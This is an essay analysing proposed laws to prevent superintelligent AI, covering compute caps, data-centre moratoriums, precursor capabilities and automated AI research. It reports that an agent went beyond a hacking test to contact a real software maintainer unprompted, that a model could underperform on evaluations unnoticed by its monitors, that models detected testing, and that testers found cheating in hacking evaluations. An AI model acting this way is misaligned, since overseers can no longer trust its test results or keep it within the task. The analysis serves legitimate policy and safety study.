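The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), U.S. Senate bill S. 4214, would restrict data centres rather than training runs. It would ban starting or continuing construction of AI data centres, and upgrading existing ones, until Congress passed certain laws. Sanders introduced it on 25 March 2026, about six months before his bill on superintelligence, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsored it in the House.

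Under the bill, a site with a single owner or operator counts as an AI data centre if it develops or runs AI models "at scale". It also counts, whatever its purpose, if its maximum load exceeds 20 megawatts and its equipment either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to one rack of servers or uses liquid cooling.

Twenty megawatts can power roughly 14,000 H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including servers and cooling. By the arithmetic above, such a site could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in about three weeks, so the figure is not especially strict. The equipment test also covers computers that have little to do with AI. The US government's Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee, which scientists use to simulate the climate and nuclear fusion, probably qualifies because it draws more than 20 megawatts and has liquid cooling. The term "at scale" is too vague, because without a number a university with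 a few hundred chips cannot tell whether it may buy more.

Congress could lift the moratorium only by passing laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centres would have to avoid raising electricity bills or harming the environment, and affected communities could reject them. None of these conditions mentions superintelligence, so Congress could meet them all and still leave it legal to build, although federal reviewers might refuse to approve its release.

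The bill also requires the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on each data centre's water, noise, wages and much else. The list omits the number of chips and the size of training runs, which a regulator of superintelligence would most want to know.

### Caps on training runs and clusters

MIRI's draft agreement sets the strictest thresholds, banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who check that the developer's code uses only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the agreement would have banned it. The cap is set low to leave a margin for better methods. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what systems can do, but think nobody can reliably predict that before training.

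The limit for post-training is lower, at 10²³ FLOP. Post-training is any training after pre-training, a model's first and usually largest stage, and includes further training of models that existed before the agreement. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download the weights of many of them, so governments cannot stop people from using these models but could try to stop them from greatly improving the models.

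The agreement would also require any cluster of connected chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility, open to inspection. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit numbers at half their maximum speed, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster just within the limit could therefore do a small run easily, but a banned one would take years. The drafters call all their figures guesses that need further study.

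### Thresholds that trigger duties

Laws in the EU, California and New York use training compute to decide which developers have safety duties. Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. Unless the Commission agrees, the developer must test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and requires developers above it to publish information about their models and report critical incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

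A badly placed threshold does less damage in these laws than in a ban. If a harmless model exceeds it, the developer has some unnecessary paperwork. Legislators should not reuse the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in a ban, because it was meant to identify the largest developers, and nobody has shown that smaller training runs are safe.

The table compares the training thresholds, including those in the two American bills on superintelligence. The last column uses the cluster of 1,000 chips from the earlier example.

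| Threshold | Law or proposal | What happens above it | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI's draft agreement | Approval and monitoring | 7 hours |
| 10²³ | MIRI's draft agreement, post-training | Ban | 3 days |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's draft agreement | Ban | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, House version | Pause, then licensing | 290 days |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Safety duties | 290 days |
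| 10²⁶ | S. 2938 | Federal testing programme | 8 years |
| 10²⁶ | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Transparency and incident reports | 8 years |

### How a cap ages

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed cap gets weaker every year. Suppose that a dangerous capability needs 10²⁵ FLOP today and that the law bans runs above 10²⁴. This leaves a tenfold margin. If the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of g each year, a margin of M lasts

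t = log M ÷ log g years.

The tenfold margin lasts about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3) with a threefold fall each year, and about 10 months with a sixteenfold fall each year.

Limits on clusters become less effective over time in the same way. If compute needs fall threefold a year, then in two and a half years one H100 could do what takes 16 H100s today. If they fall sixteenfold a year, one H100 could do it in a year's time. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, so their agreement restricts research into better methods as well as compute.

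The compute needed to reach a given capability can fall suddenly, which gives regulators less warning than a gradual decline would. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut it by a factor of about seven by one estimate, and by 10 to 50 times for large models according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Another discovery of that size could use up a tenfold margin in a compute limit before officials had heard of it.

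### How fast compute needs are falling

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who examined the pre-training of language models released between 2012 and 2023. More recent estimates are mostly higher. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher studied models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, he took the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier one and drew a line through their compute and release dates. The compute required fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on average when he weighted the lines by his own judgement of their importance.

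Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the competing estimates and gives its author's best guess of 10-fold a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Stated range | A tenfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 1.5× to 64× (95% interval) | 2.1 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI, author's best guess | 2× to 50× (80% interval) | 1 year |
| 16× | MIRI, median line | None | 10 months |
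| 20× | MIRI, forecast for the next year | 2× to 200× (80% interval) | 9 months |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | None | 7 months |

The ranges matter more than the best guesses. On Scher's forecast, a tenfold margin could last from five months to more than three years. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, likewise found that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

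Estimates of how quickly AI training becomes more compute-efficient are uncertain, partly because companies rarely publish how much compute they used, so researchers fit trends to a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports direct estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, and describes the method as quite unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, in a year, so it is more likely that OpenAI already had better methods than xAI. Companies also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

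Scher's figures are for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability. Developers who are catching up can learn from the leader's published methods and train on its outputs. If a ban worked, there would be no superintelligence to copy, so a compute cap meant to prevent the first one might stay effective for longer than his figures suggest. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought a 16- to 26-fold fall was plausible for the cost of reaching a benchmark score, but too high as a measure of catch-up progress.

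A cap might also slow the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network. Epoch AI reports that the transformer's advantage was about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If gains generally grow with scale in this way, some of the measured progress came from training larger models, and a cap would prevent further progress of that kind. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's cap.

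Much of the recent progress in AI may come from better training data. Companies spend billions on it, and Epoch AI notes that models recently improved a lot without much growth in training compute. Gains from data could continue under a cap on compute. A regulator cannot yet tell how much of the progress comes from data, so it would be unwise to assume that a cap will slow progress enough to stay safely below the compute needed to build superintelligent AI.

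### What a cap on training runs misses

Developers now follow a model's first stage of training with a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. According to estimates collected by Epoch AI, a single improvement in post-training usually raises performance as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would. A small amount of later training can therefore improve a model more than its FLOP count suggests.

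California and the EU count later training towards a model's total computation. MIRI's draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for each run of later training, so a developer might try to split long training into several shorter runs. Inspectors would have to approve every run above 10²² FLOP, which would probably expose the plan, but it would be simpler to add the runs together.

A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's outputs, a method called distillation. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of Google's language model BERT for 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a developer could copy most of what a 10²⁵ FLOP model can do with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, well below MIRI's cap. The EU's rules partly address this by counting the compute used to generate artificial training data. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June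 2025, covered distilled copies of frontier models if the compute used for distillation cost more than $5 million.

The computation used to run a model is harder to cap than the computation used to train it, and limits on training do not restrict how much a model is run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that extra compute during deployment can improve a system's outputs. A model may work on one question for hours, or a company may run thousands of copies together. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight, while training on one takes about six. The 1,000 chips that spent 290 days training a model could then, in theory, spend another 290 days generating three times as much text as the model learned from, though real systems generate text less efficiently than they train. Scher and colleagues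 acknowledge this problem and hope to stop training before any model becomes dangerous enough for its use to need controls.

Developers can also split a training run across several sites. In late 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, this took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. MIRI's definition of a cluster covers separate machines if they are "networked to perform workloads together", so moving the chips apart would not make such a run legal, though it would make it harder to find. S. 4214's 20-megawatt test is easier to avoid because it applies to each site or group of connected sites. A company could build ten 19-megawatt centres in ten towns, and prosecutors would then have to rely on the words "at scale".

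Most of the work done in data centres is unrelated to developing superintelligent AI. The chips that could train a dangerous model are also used to answer customers' questions, check software for errors and study proteins. MIRI's draft would let monitored centres keep running existing models. A moratorium on construction does not distinguish between uses, so it could block both OpenAI and a hospital group that wanted its own centre to analyse scans.

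### The argument over a moratorium

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez present the moratorium mainly as a way to slow AI down until Congress has passed laws to protect workers, consumers and the environment, rather than as a ban on superintelligence. Their announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), adds that more than 100 local communities had already adopted moratoriums. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data center construction* (2026) linked the local opposition to rising electricity prices and judged the federal bill unlikely to advance in either chamber. The bill, like Sanders's later one, will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

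Even ControlAI opposes banning data centres in a single country. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that companies would instead spend the money on better algorithms to run in their existing centres, or build new centres abroad. To show how much algorithms can improve, they cite the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who put the original cost of training the language model GPT-2 at about $43,000 and the cost of training an equivalent today at $73. That is a nearly 600-fold fall since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year, and part of the saving came from better chips. The example therefore fits the lowest estimates in the table better than the highest.

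A moratorium would not stop superintelligence, but it could delay it. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, the combined gain is fifteenfold a year, and a thousandfold gain takes about 2.6 years. With compute frozen, the same gain would take 6.3 years. If efficiency instead improves 16-fold a year, the freeze lengthens the time only from 1.6 years to 2.5. The real delay would be shorter still, because a company could move chips from serving customers to training its next model.

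The bill partly answers the argument about moving abroad. It would ban American exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training and running AI models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. But China could still make its own chips.

Leahy and Alfour also object that the United States would be disarming alone. Chips and current AI systems have military and scientific uses, they write, so a country that restricts them by itself loses power to its rivals. They would prefer an international agreement whose limits take effect only once enough countries have joined. The sponsors' evidence supports such an agreement more than a moratorium in one country. The sponsors quote the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who said they would support a pause or try to slow down if other countries did the same.

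ControlAI's British draft is only partly consistent with this argument. It requires reports about compute but doesn't limit it, which puts British companies at little disadvantage. But without waiting for other countries, it would also ban automated AI research in Britain, which is a precursor that also has plenty of economic value.

### Who should adjust the threshold

Regulators will face pressure both to raise and to lower a fixed threshold for training compute. As chips get cheaper, a growing number of ordinary companies will reach the threshold and want it raised. As methods improve, a model trained at that threshold becomes more capable, which is a reason to lower it. Raising the threshold may be sensible for laws that only require reports, since regulators have limited time to read them. But a cap meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach has to be lowered as methods improve,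 because developers can then reach that capability with less compute.

Legislatures are too slow to update thresholds alone. Under S. 2938, any change to the threshold would need a joint resolution of Congress, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In California, a state department will recommend changes each year and the legislature will decide. The European Commission can change its threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or member states object within a few months.

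Adjusting the compute threshold yearly, as in the House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, may still be too slow. If the compute needed falls 16-fold a year, a tenfold margin is gone two months before the first review. If reviews were quarterly, the compute needed would only halve between them.

MIRI's draft would allow faster changes, because the head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. At first the council would consist of the United States and China, so either country could restore the old limit by withholding consent, even if there were good evidence for the new one.

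It would be better for the cap to fall automatically. A statute could lower it by, say, a quarter every three months, or roughly threefold each year. The regulator could lower it faster on published evidence, but would need the legislature's approval to slow the schedule or raise the cap. Each new figure should apply only to runs that start after its publication, so that a lawful 290-day run does not become a crime partway through. If such a run became dangerous, the regulator could order the developer to stop it without bringing a prosecution.

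The regulator would also need better evidence than outside researchers have now. The law could require developers to report the compute, methods and test results for every large run, including those well below the cap. MIRI's proposed monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would help provide this evidence, because officials could test the resulting models and track how capable the models trained with the same amount of compute become from year to year.

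Even a well-run schedule for lowering the cap would become hard to enforce fairly soon. A cap that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP would reach 10²² in just over four years if it fell threefold a year, and in about 20 months if it fell 16-fold a year. At 10²² FLOP, the law would forbid training that someone could do in a week on 16 chips, so officials would have to search offices and university departments instead of a few very large data centres.

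## Dangerous capabilities as precursors

A law can also restrict what an AI system is able to do, regardless of how many chips its developer used. Legislators would choose a trigger capability, which is a measured ability that activates legal duties before anyone has built superintelligence. For example, a developer might have to stop training and notify a regulator once its model can break into a bank's network by itself.

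A legal trigger based on dangerous capabilities does not weaken as training gets cheaper, and it is more directly related to the danger than a count of arithmetic operations. But testers can find a capability only after some version of the model has it, and they may miss it.

### The four precursor skills

The trigger capabilities in ControlAI's draft are its four precursor skills, which section 5 defines.

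- Cyberattack means gaining unauthorised access to computer systems and networks.
- Human manipulation means persuading or deceiving people into actions that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm, or that materially threaten public safety, public health or national security.
- Acquiring money means obtaining or controlling enough of it to buy infrastructure, services, staff or other resources.
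- Developing high-risk technology means designing, making, modifying or procuring things that present a substantial risk to the public or to national security, such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

The system must be able to do these things "independently", but people may still supply resources or follow its directions. A chatbot that guided a technician through every step of making a nerve agent could therefore have the high-risk technology skill, even if only the technician handled the chemicals.

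A system with all four skills could break into networks, persuade people to help, pay for what it needed and build weapons, so they are a sensible group to watch. But some of the skills, taken individually, also cover ordinary software. The draft sets no minimum sum of money, and £20 is enough to rent a server for a while, so a program that sells T-shirts online might have the financial skill. Ordinary cars also fit one of the draft's examples of high-risk technology, vehicles "capable of causing physical harm".

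Under Section 5, a skill counts as a precursor only if growth in it indicates that superintelligence is near, which selling more T-shirts does not. But the draft requires the Home Secretary to list all four skills, so a developer would struggle to persuade a court that one of them is not a precursor. It would be better to put a minimum level in each definition, such as the ability to earn enough to rent a large data centre.

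### Can current models hack independently?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built two simulated networks for models to attack. The Last Ones imitates a company's network. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish the other network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment.

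In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

The testers chose the target and gave the models network access, but the models worked out the attacks themselves, which is independent enough for section 5. The attacks were easier than real ones because nobody was defending the networks and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had network access. But section 5 does not require a difficult target, and breaking into further machines inside a network is still unauthorised access. On a plain reading of section 5, at least one model had the skill by April 2026.

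The evidence about Astra is stronger. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level of cybersecurity capability if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model at this level.

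Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so OpenAI built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs websites' code in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer when a hardened browser opened a file. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

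*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the outside security company Irregular, was more cautious. It found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened". Their disagreement could affect whether Astra belongs in OpenAI's Critical category, but Astra has the precursor skill either way.

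### Persuasion and manipulation

Researchers at AISI, Oxford and two other universities compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026). They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the main task, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

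AI changed people's ratings more than the 56 elite debaters among the human persuaders did. Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, could research them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
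| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching, against AI held to human speed and message length | 0.0 |

The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages, so it probably won by supplying more information faster. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

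None of this quite shows the skill defined in section 5. The draft excludes opinions and other conduct that the European Convention on Human Rights protects as free expression, so changing someone's mind about a policy does not count. Persuading someone to give to charity does lead to an action, but it does not count either because the action harms nobody. The definition also requires an ability that is not "materially limited by the nature of the action", so a system that could persuade people to donate but not to commit arson would fall outside it.

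No ethics committee would approve a study that tested whether a chatbot could persuade volunteers to commit arson. Testers would have to use role play or harmless requests instead, and a court would have to decide how much the results prove. Testing a model's skill with high-risk technology raises the same problem, since nobody should let a model make a nerve agent to find out whether it can. The ability to earn money is easier to test, because testers can give a model a small budget and measure what it earns.

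One model has tried manipulation without being asked. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations during a hacking test. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, counted 19 such instances across 122 attempts between 25 and 28 July 2026. In the most serious, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and tried to win over the maintainer of a real software project as part of an attack. The attempt failed, so it is poor evidence of persuasive ability, but it shows a model trying to use two of the four skills on its own initiative.

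### Duties on developers

The precursor skills would have no legal effect until the Home Secretary specifies them in regulations, and the draft sets no deadline for doing so. Section 13 would then require developers to take precautions against "material improvements" in those skills, but having one would not make a model illegal.

The precautions must include at least three measures. Developers would have to filter their training data to reduce material that could noticeably improve a precursor skill, and make sure that training did not reward behaviour that contributes to one. They would also have to identify and manage transferable abilities, which are not precursor skills themselves but are likely to improve one because they use the same techniques or knowledge. A developer who ignored these rules without a reasonable excuse could be fined, and the breach could help to prove recklessness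 in a prosecution for reckless development.

These regulations would stand unless either House voted them down. The Commons last voted down any regulations in 1979. Adding a fifth skill would require a vote in both Houses. The case for requiring a vote on the precautions is at least as strong, because they would determine how much ordinary AI training the law restricts.

### What counts as a material improvement

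Under section 13, an improvement is material if "a person with relevant expertise" in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's capacity. The regulations may specify tests and thresholds, but a court would treat the results as evidence and could still reach a different conclusion.

Experts can disagree in good faith about how capable a model is. Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview's cyber abilities* recounts an argument over whether Anthropic had exaggerated its model's hacking skill. Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of tests, and its release had not led to a catastrophe. A new model can also improve more at some skills than others. Irregular scored Astra at 52% for evading detection, barely above the 51% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas OpenAI reported a large gain in exploiting flaws.

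Small tests make this harder. Mythos Preview went from three successes in ten on The Last Ones to six in ten, which looks like a doubling. Suppose that the two versions were equally good and chance alone divided the nine successes between them. The newer version would then get six or more with probability

P = Σ C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) ÷ C(20, 9), for k = 6 to 9, which is about 0.18.

Most statisticians would not find that difference convincing alone. An expert would also notice that the newer version finished Cooling Tower, which the older one never did, and would probably call the improvement material. But a developer could find another expert to argue that it is not. The regulations should at least specify the number of attempts and how large a difference must be to count as material.

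The draft also does not specify what to compare a model with. A new model starts training as random numbers that cannot hack anything, so almost every competent model would improve materially on its own starting point. If the comparison is with the developer's previous model, a company could improve in steps too small to call meaningful. The regulations could avoid both problems by setting a fixed reference, for example by naming the best model on sale when the Act came into force and forbidding material improvements beyond it.

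### Why the skills are hard to isolate

Understanding why a program crashes helps a programmer make it crash on purpose, and the same seems to be true of AI. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general. These similar rates are what one would expect if better programming caused better hacking, though they do not prove that it does.

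GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how language models' programming skill can also help people remove the safeguards from biological AI models whose weights are public. Programming is therefore an obvious example of a transferable ability that developers would have to "manage" under section 13. Most companies could cope if managing it means keeping records and running extra tests, but if it means limiting that ability, the law would restrict most general AI training in Britain.

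The duty on rewards has a similar problem. Regulators could forbid training that rewards a model for breaking into systems while allowing rewards for finding and fixing flaws, but good defensive training often rewards a model for exploiting a flaw, since that is the surest way to show the flaw is real. Persuasion is no easier to restrict. If AI out-persuades people by supplying more facts, anything that makes a chatbot better informed could also make it more persuasive.

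Filtering the training data works best when the dangerous knowledge is specialised. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering by training several language models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on data without texts useful for biological weapons. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing material. But they could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a web search.

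Results for specialised biological models are less encouraging. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering protein models was effective and selective, but that its effects did not necessarily survive further training. GovAI thinks filtering slows attackers down without stopping them. For hacking, filtering will probably achieve even less, because a model can learn much of what it needs from the ordinary code that makes it useful.

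The American proposal would deal with dangerous capabilities later in a model's life. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Senator Sanders's office, describes a new agency that would monitor systems for dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and supervise their removal. Training a model to refuse to carry out such attacks is fairly easy, but it leaves the ability in place. Removing the ability could also make the model worse at programming.

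### Proportionality and the precautionary assessment

ControlAI's draft has two safeguards against an overly broad rule. One is in Section 13, which requires the burden on each person to be proportionate to the risk that their activities will materially improve a precursor skill, so a company that trains a model to sort email would face little more than paperwork.

The proportionality test helps small and specialised developers much more than general ones. It weighs the burden on a developer against the chance that training will improve a dangerous capability, but it doesn't consider how harmful that improvement would be or how useful the model is. Training a large programming model will almost certainly make it better at hacking, so the company training it could face the heaviest burden even if its customers only wanted better accounting software. The test should take a model's legitimate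 uses into account.

The other safeguard is a "precautionary assessment", which the Home Secretary must lay before Parliament before making the regulations. It must describe how a developer's work could improve a skill and how each precaution would reduce that risk. It must also give the evidence or reasoning for concluding that the precautions together are adequate and restrict no more than the risks require.

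An assessment of this kind could expose a careless rule, and a developer could ask a court to review it. But an adequate precaution may have to be broad. If every known way of preventing better hacking also prevents better programming, the draft leaves the Home Secretary to choose between accepting a precaution that works poorly and concluding that the risks require a very broad restriction.

The assessment should also consider what is available elsewhere. AISI found that two leading Chinese models with downloadable weights hacked about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Forbidding a British company to build a model no more capable than one anyone can download would bring little safety. The Home Secretary must review the assessment at least every six months. If the 4.7-month doubling time held, the hacking tasks that models can complete would become about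 2.4 times as long in six months, so even reviews that frequent may be too slow.

### Thresholds that companies set

Several AI companies already use trigger capabilities voluntarily, often with more precise thresholds than those in section 5 of the draft. OpenAI's Critical level specifies unknown flaws and hardened targets, while section 5 would also cover using an old password to get into a dentist's computer system.

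In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold, although it had rated earlier models only High. It therefore delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. At first, the company limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

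But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged its own safeguards sufficient. It began releasing Astra two days after announcing that the model was Critical. Companies can also change what they measure. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities its framework tracks, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. OpenAI's 2025 revision also lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

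Lawmakers could copy the companies' precise capability levels but not let the companies revise them. The law would name a level, an independent tester would test models against it, and the duties would start when the tester could no longer rule out that a model had reached it. Unlike a general duty to avoid improvement, this would not affect most programming models until they approached that level.

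### When tests underestimate a model

A capability can serve as a legal trigger only if testers detect it, and they can miss it if they give the model too little computing time. AISI capped one set of hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens per attempt so that it could compare models over time, and it acknowledges that the cap understates what they can do. GPT-5.5 did not always solve one of the longest tasks under the cap, but solved it every time without the cap. In the simulated networks, performance was still rising at 100 million tokens.

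Safeguards can also hide a model's abilities. Astra refused 91.5% of requests when OpenAI tested attempts to trick it into hacking. OpenAI measured Astra's hacking ability on a version with fewer restrictions, and the law should require developers to do the same.

A model that knows it is being tested is harder to deal with. In April 2026, AISI placed an AI agent in an isolated test environment, and the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was. A model that can do this could behave differently when tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to underperform in evaluations, it could do so without the company's monitors catching it, even though they read its written reasoning. This shows that Astra can hide an ability when instructed, not that it chooses to, but a regulator could not rely on the monitors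 to tell whether it does.

Scores can also be too high. A model may have seen the answers in training, or it may cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its hacking evaluations. Testers can correct for both problems by writing new tasks and reading records of what the model did. A score that is too low is more dangerous for a law about superintelligence, because nobody has a reason to check it again.

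Section 13 could make this worse, because it requires improvements to be judged on "evidence reasonably available at the relevant time". A developer that ran only minimal tests might argue that no evidence of improvement was available. A court could answer that better evidence was easy to get, but the regulations should settle the point by setting minimum standards for computing time, access to the least restricted version and outside testers. Developers should also have to repeat the tests on each new version, because Mythos Preview went from failing Cooling Tower to finishing it within about a month, under the same name.

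## Automated AI research as a precursor

A regulator who reviews thresholds every six months assumes that AI will keep improving at roughly its present speed. That could stop being true if AI systems take over the research. A laboratory would use its best model to develop a better one, the better model would do the same work faster, and people would have less time to check each new version. Section 14 of ControlAI's draft sets the same penalties for pursuing this kind of automated research as for developing superintelligence.

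The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (30 November 2026) uses "AI R&D automation" to mean the growing delegation of research to AI, which becomes recursive self-improvement once no human is needed.

Whether each round would really be faster depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research each month. Suppose also that doubling the total amount of research ever done doubles the software's efficiency r times. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

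2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 8.5 and the third takes 6. On paper, infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months, so in practice something else would have to run short, such as chips. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last and the loop fizzles out. Nobody knows what r is, partly because estimates of how fast compute needs are falling vary so much.

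Scher and colleagues think a closed loop might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Their agreement is therefore meant to stop progress before any system can automate AI research. Some of the forecasters they cite expect systems to reach that point between 2028 and 2033.

### How far the loop has closed

AI already improves AI in small ways. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had sped up a calculation used to train Gemini, cutting Gemini's training time by 1%.

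The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham about automated AI research on 29 November. According to Inc. Russia's (2026) account of the letter, Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI played a substantial part in more than 90% of the company's research. At OpenAI, the average researcher managed agents whose daily output equalled almost six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year. By September, those agents would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares, at OpenAI's public prices.

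These are large changes in how much of the work AI does, but they don't measure how much faster the research goes. Suppose Claude's 26% is a share of working time and Claude did all of it instantly. The other 74% would take as long as before, so the research would go 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, because people have to supervise it.

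Anthropic had not recorded any case of a new model being developed fully autonomously. The letter adds that a shortage of chips or new training data could slow the loop, as could models' inability to interpret ambiguous results by themselves. The institute warned that AI research could still speed up substantially in 2027, but acknowledged that this was conjecture and that many of its figures came from the developers. Burnham was a little less cautious. The Associated Press reported that he told MPs recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months".

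Partial automation can be dangerous too. Inc. Russia reports that if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and undetected errors could affect the next generation of models. This seems the more immediate worry because it does not depend on the value of r.

### Sections 6 and 14

Section 6 of ControlAI's draft defines automated AI research as the objective of enabling AI systems "acting with material autonomy" to carry out AI research and development to a substantial extent. It lists six kinds of work:

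- producing, choosing or refining hypotheses, architectures, training methods or experimental designs;
- designing, building, training, testing or optimising AI systems or their components;
- acquiring or generating data or training signals to improve AI;
- designing or changing feedback, reward or self-correction mechanisms;
- managing or carrying out entire research or engineering workflows;
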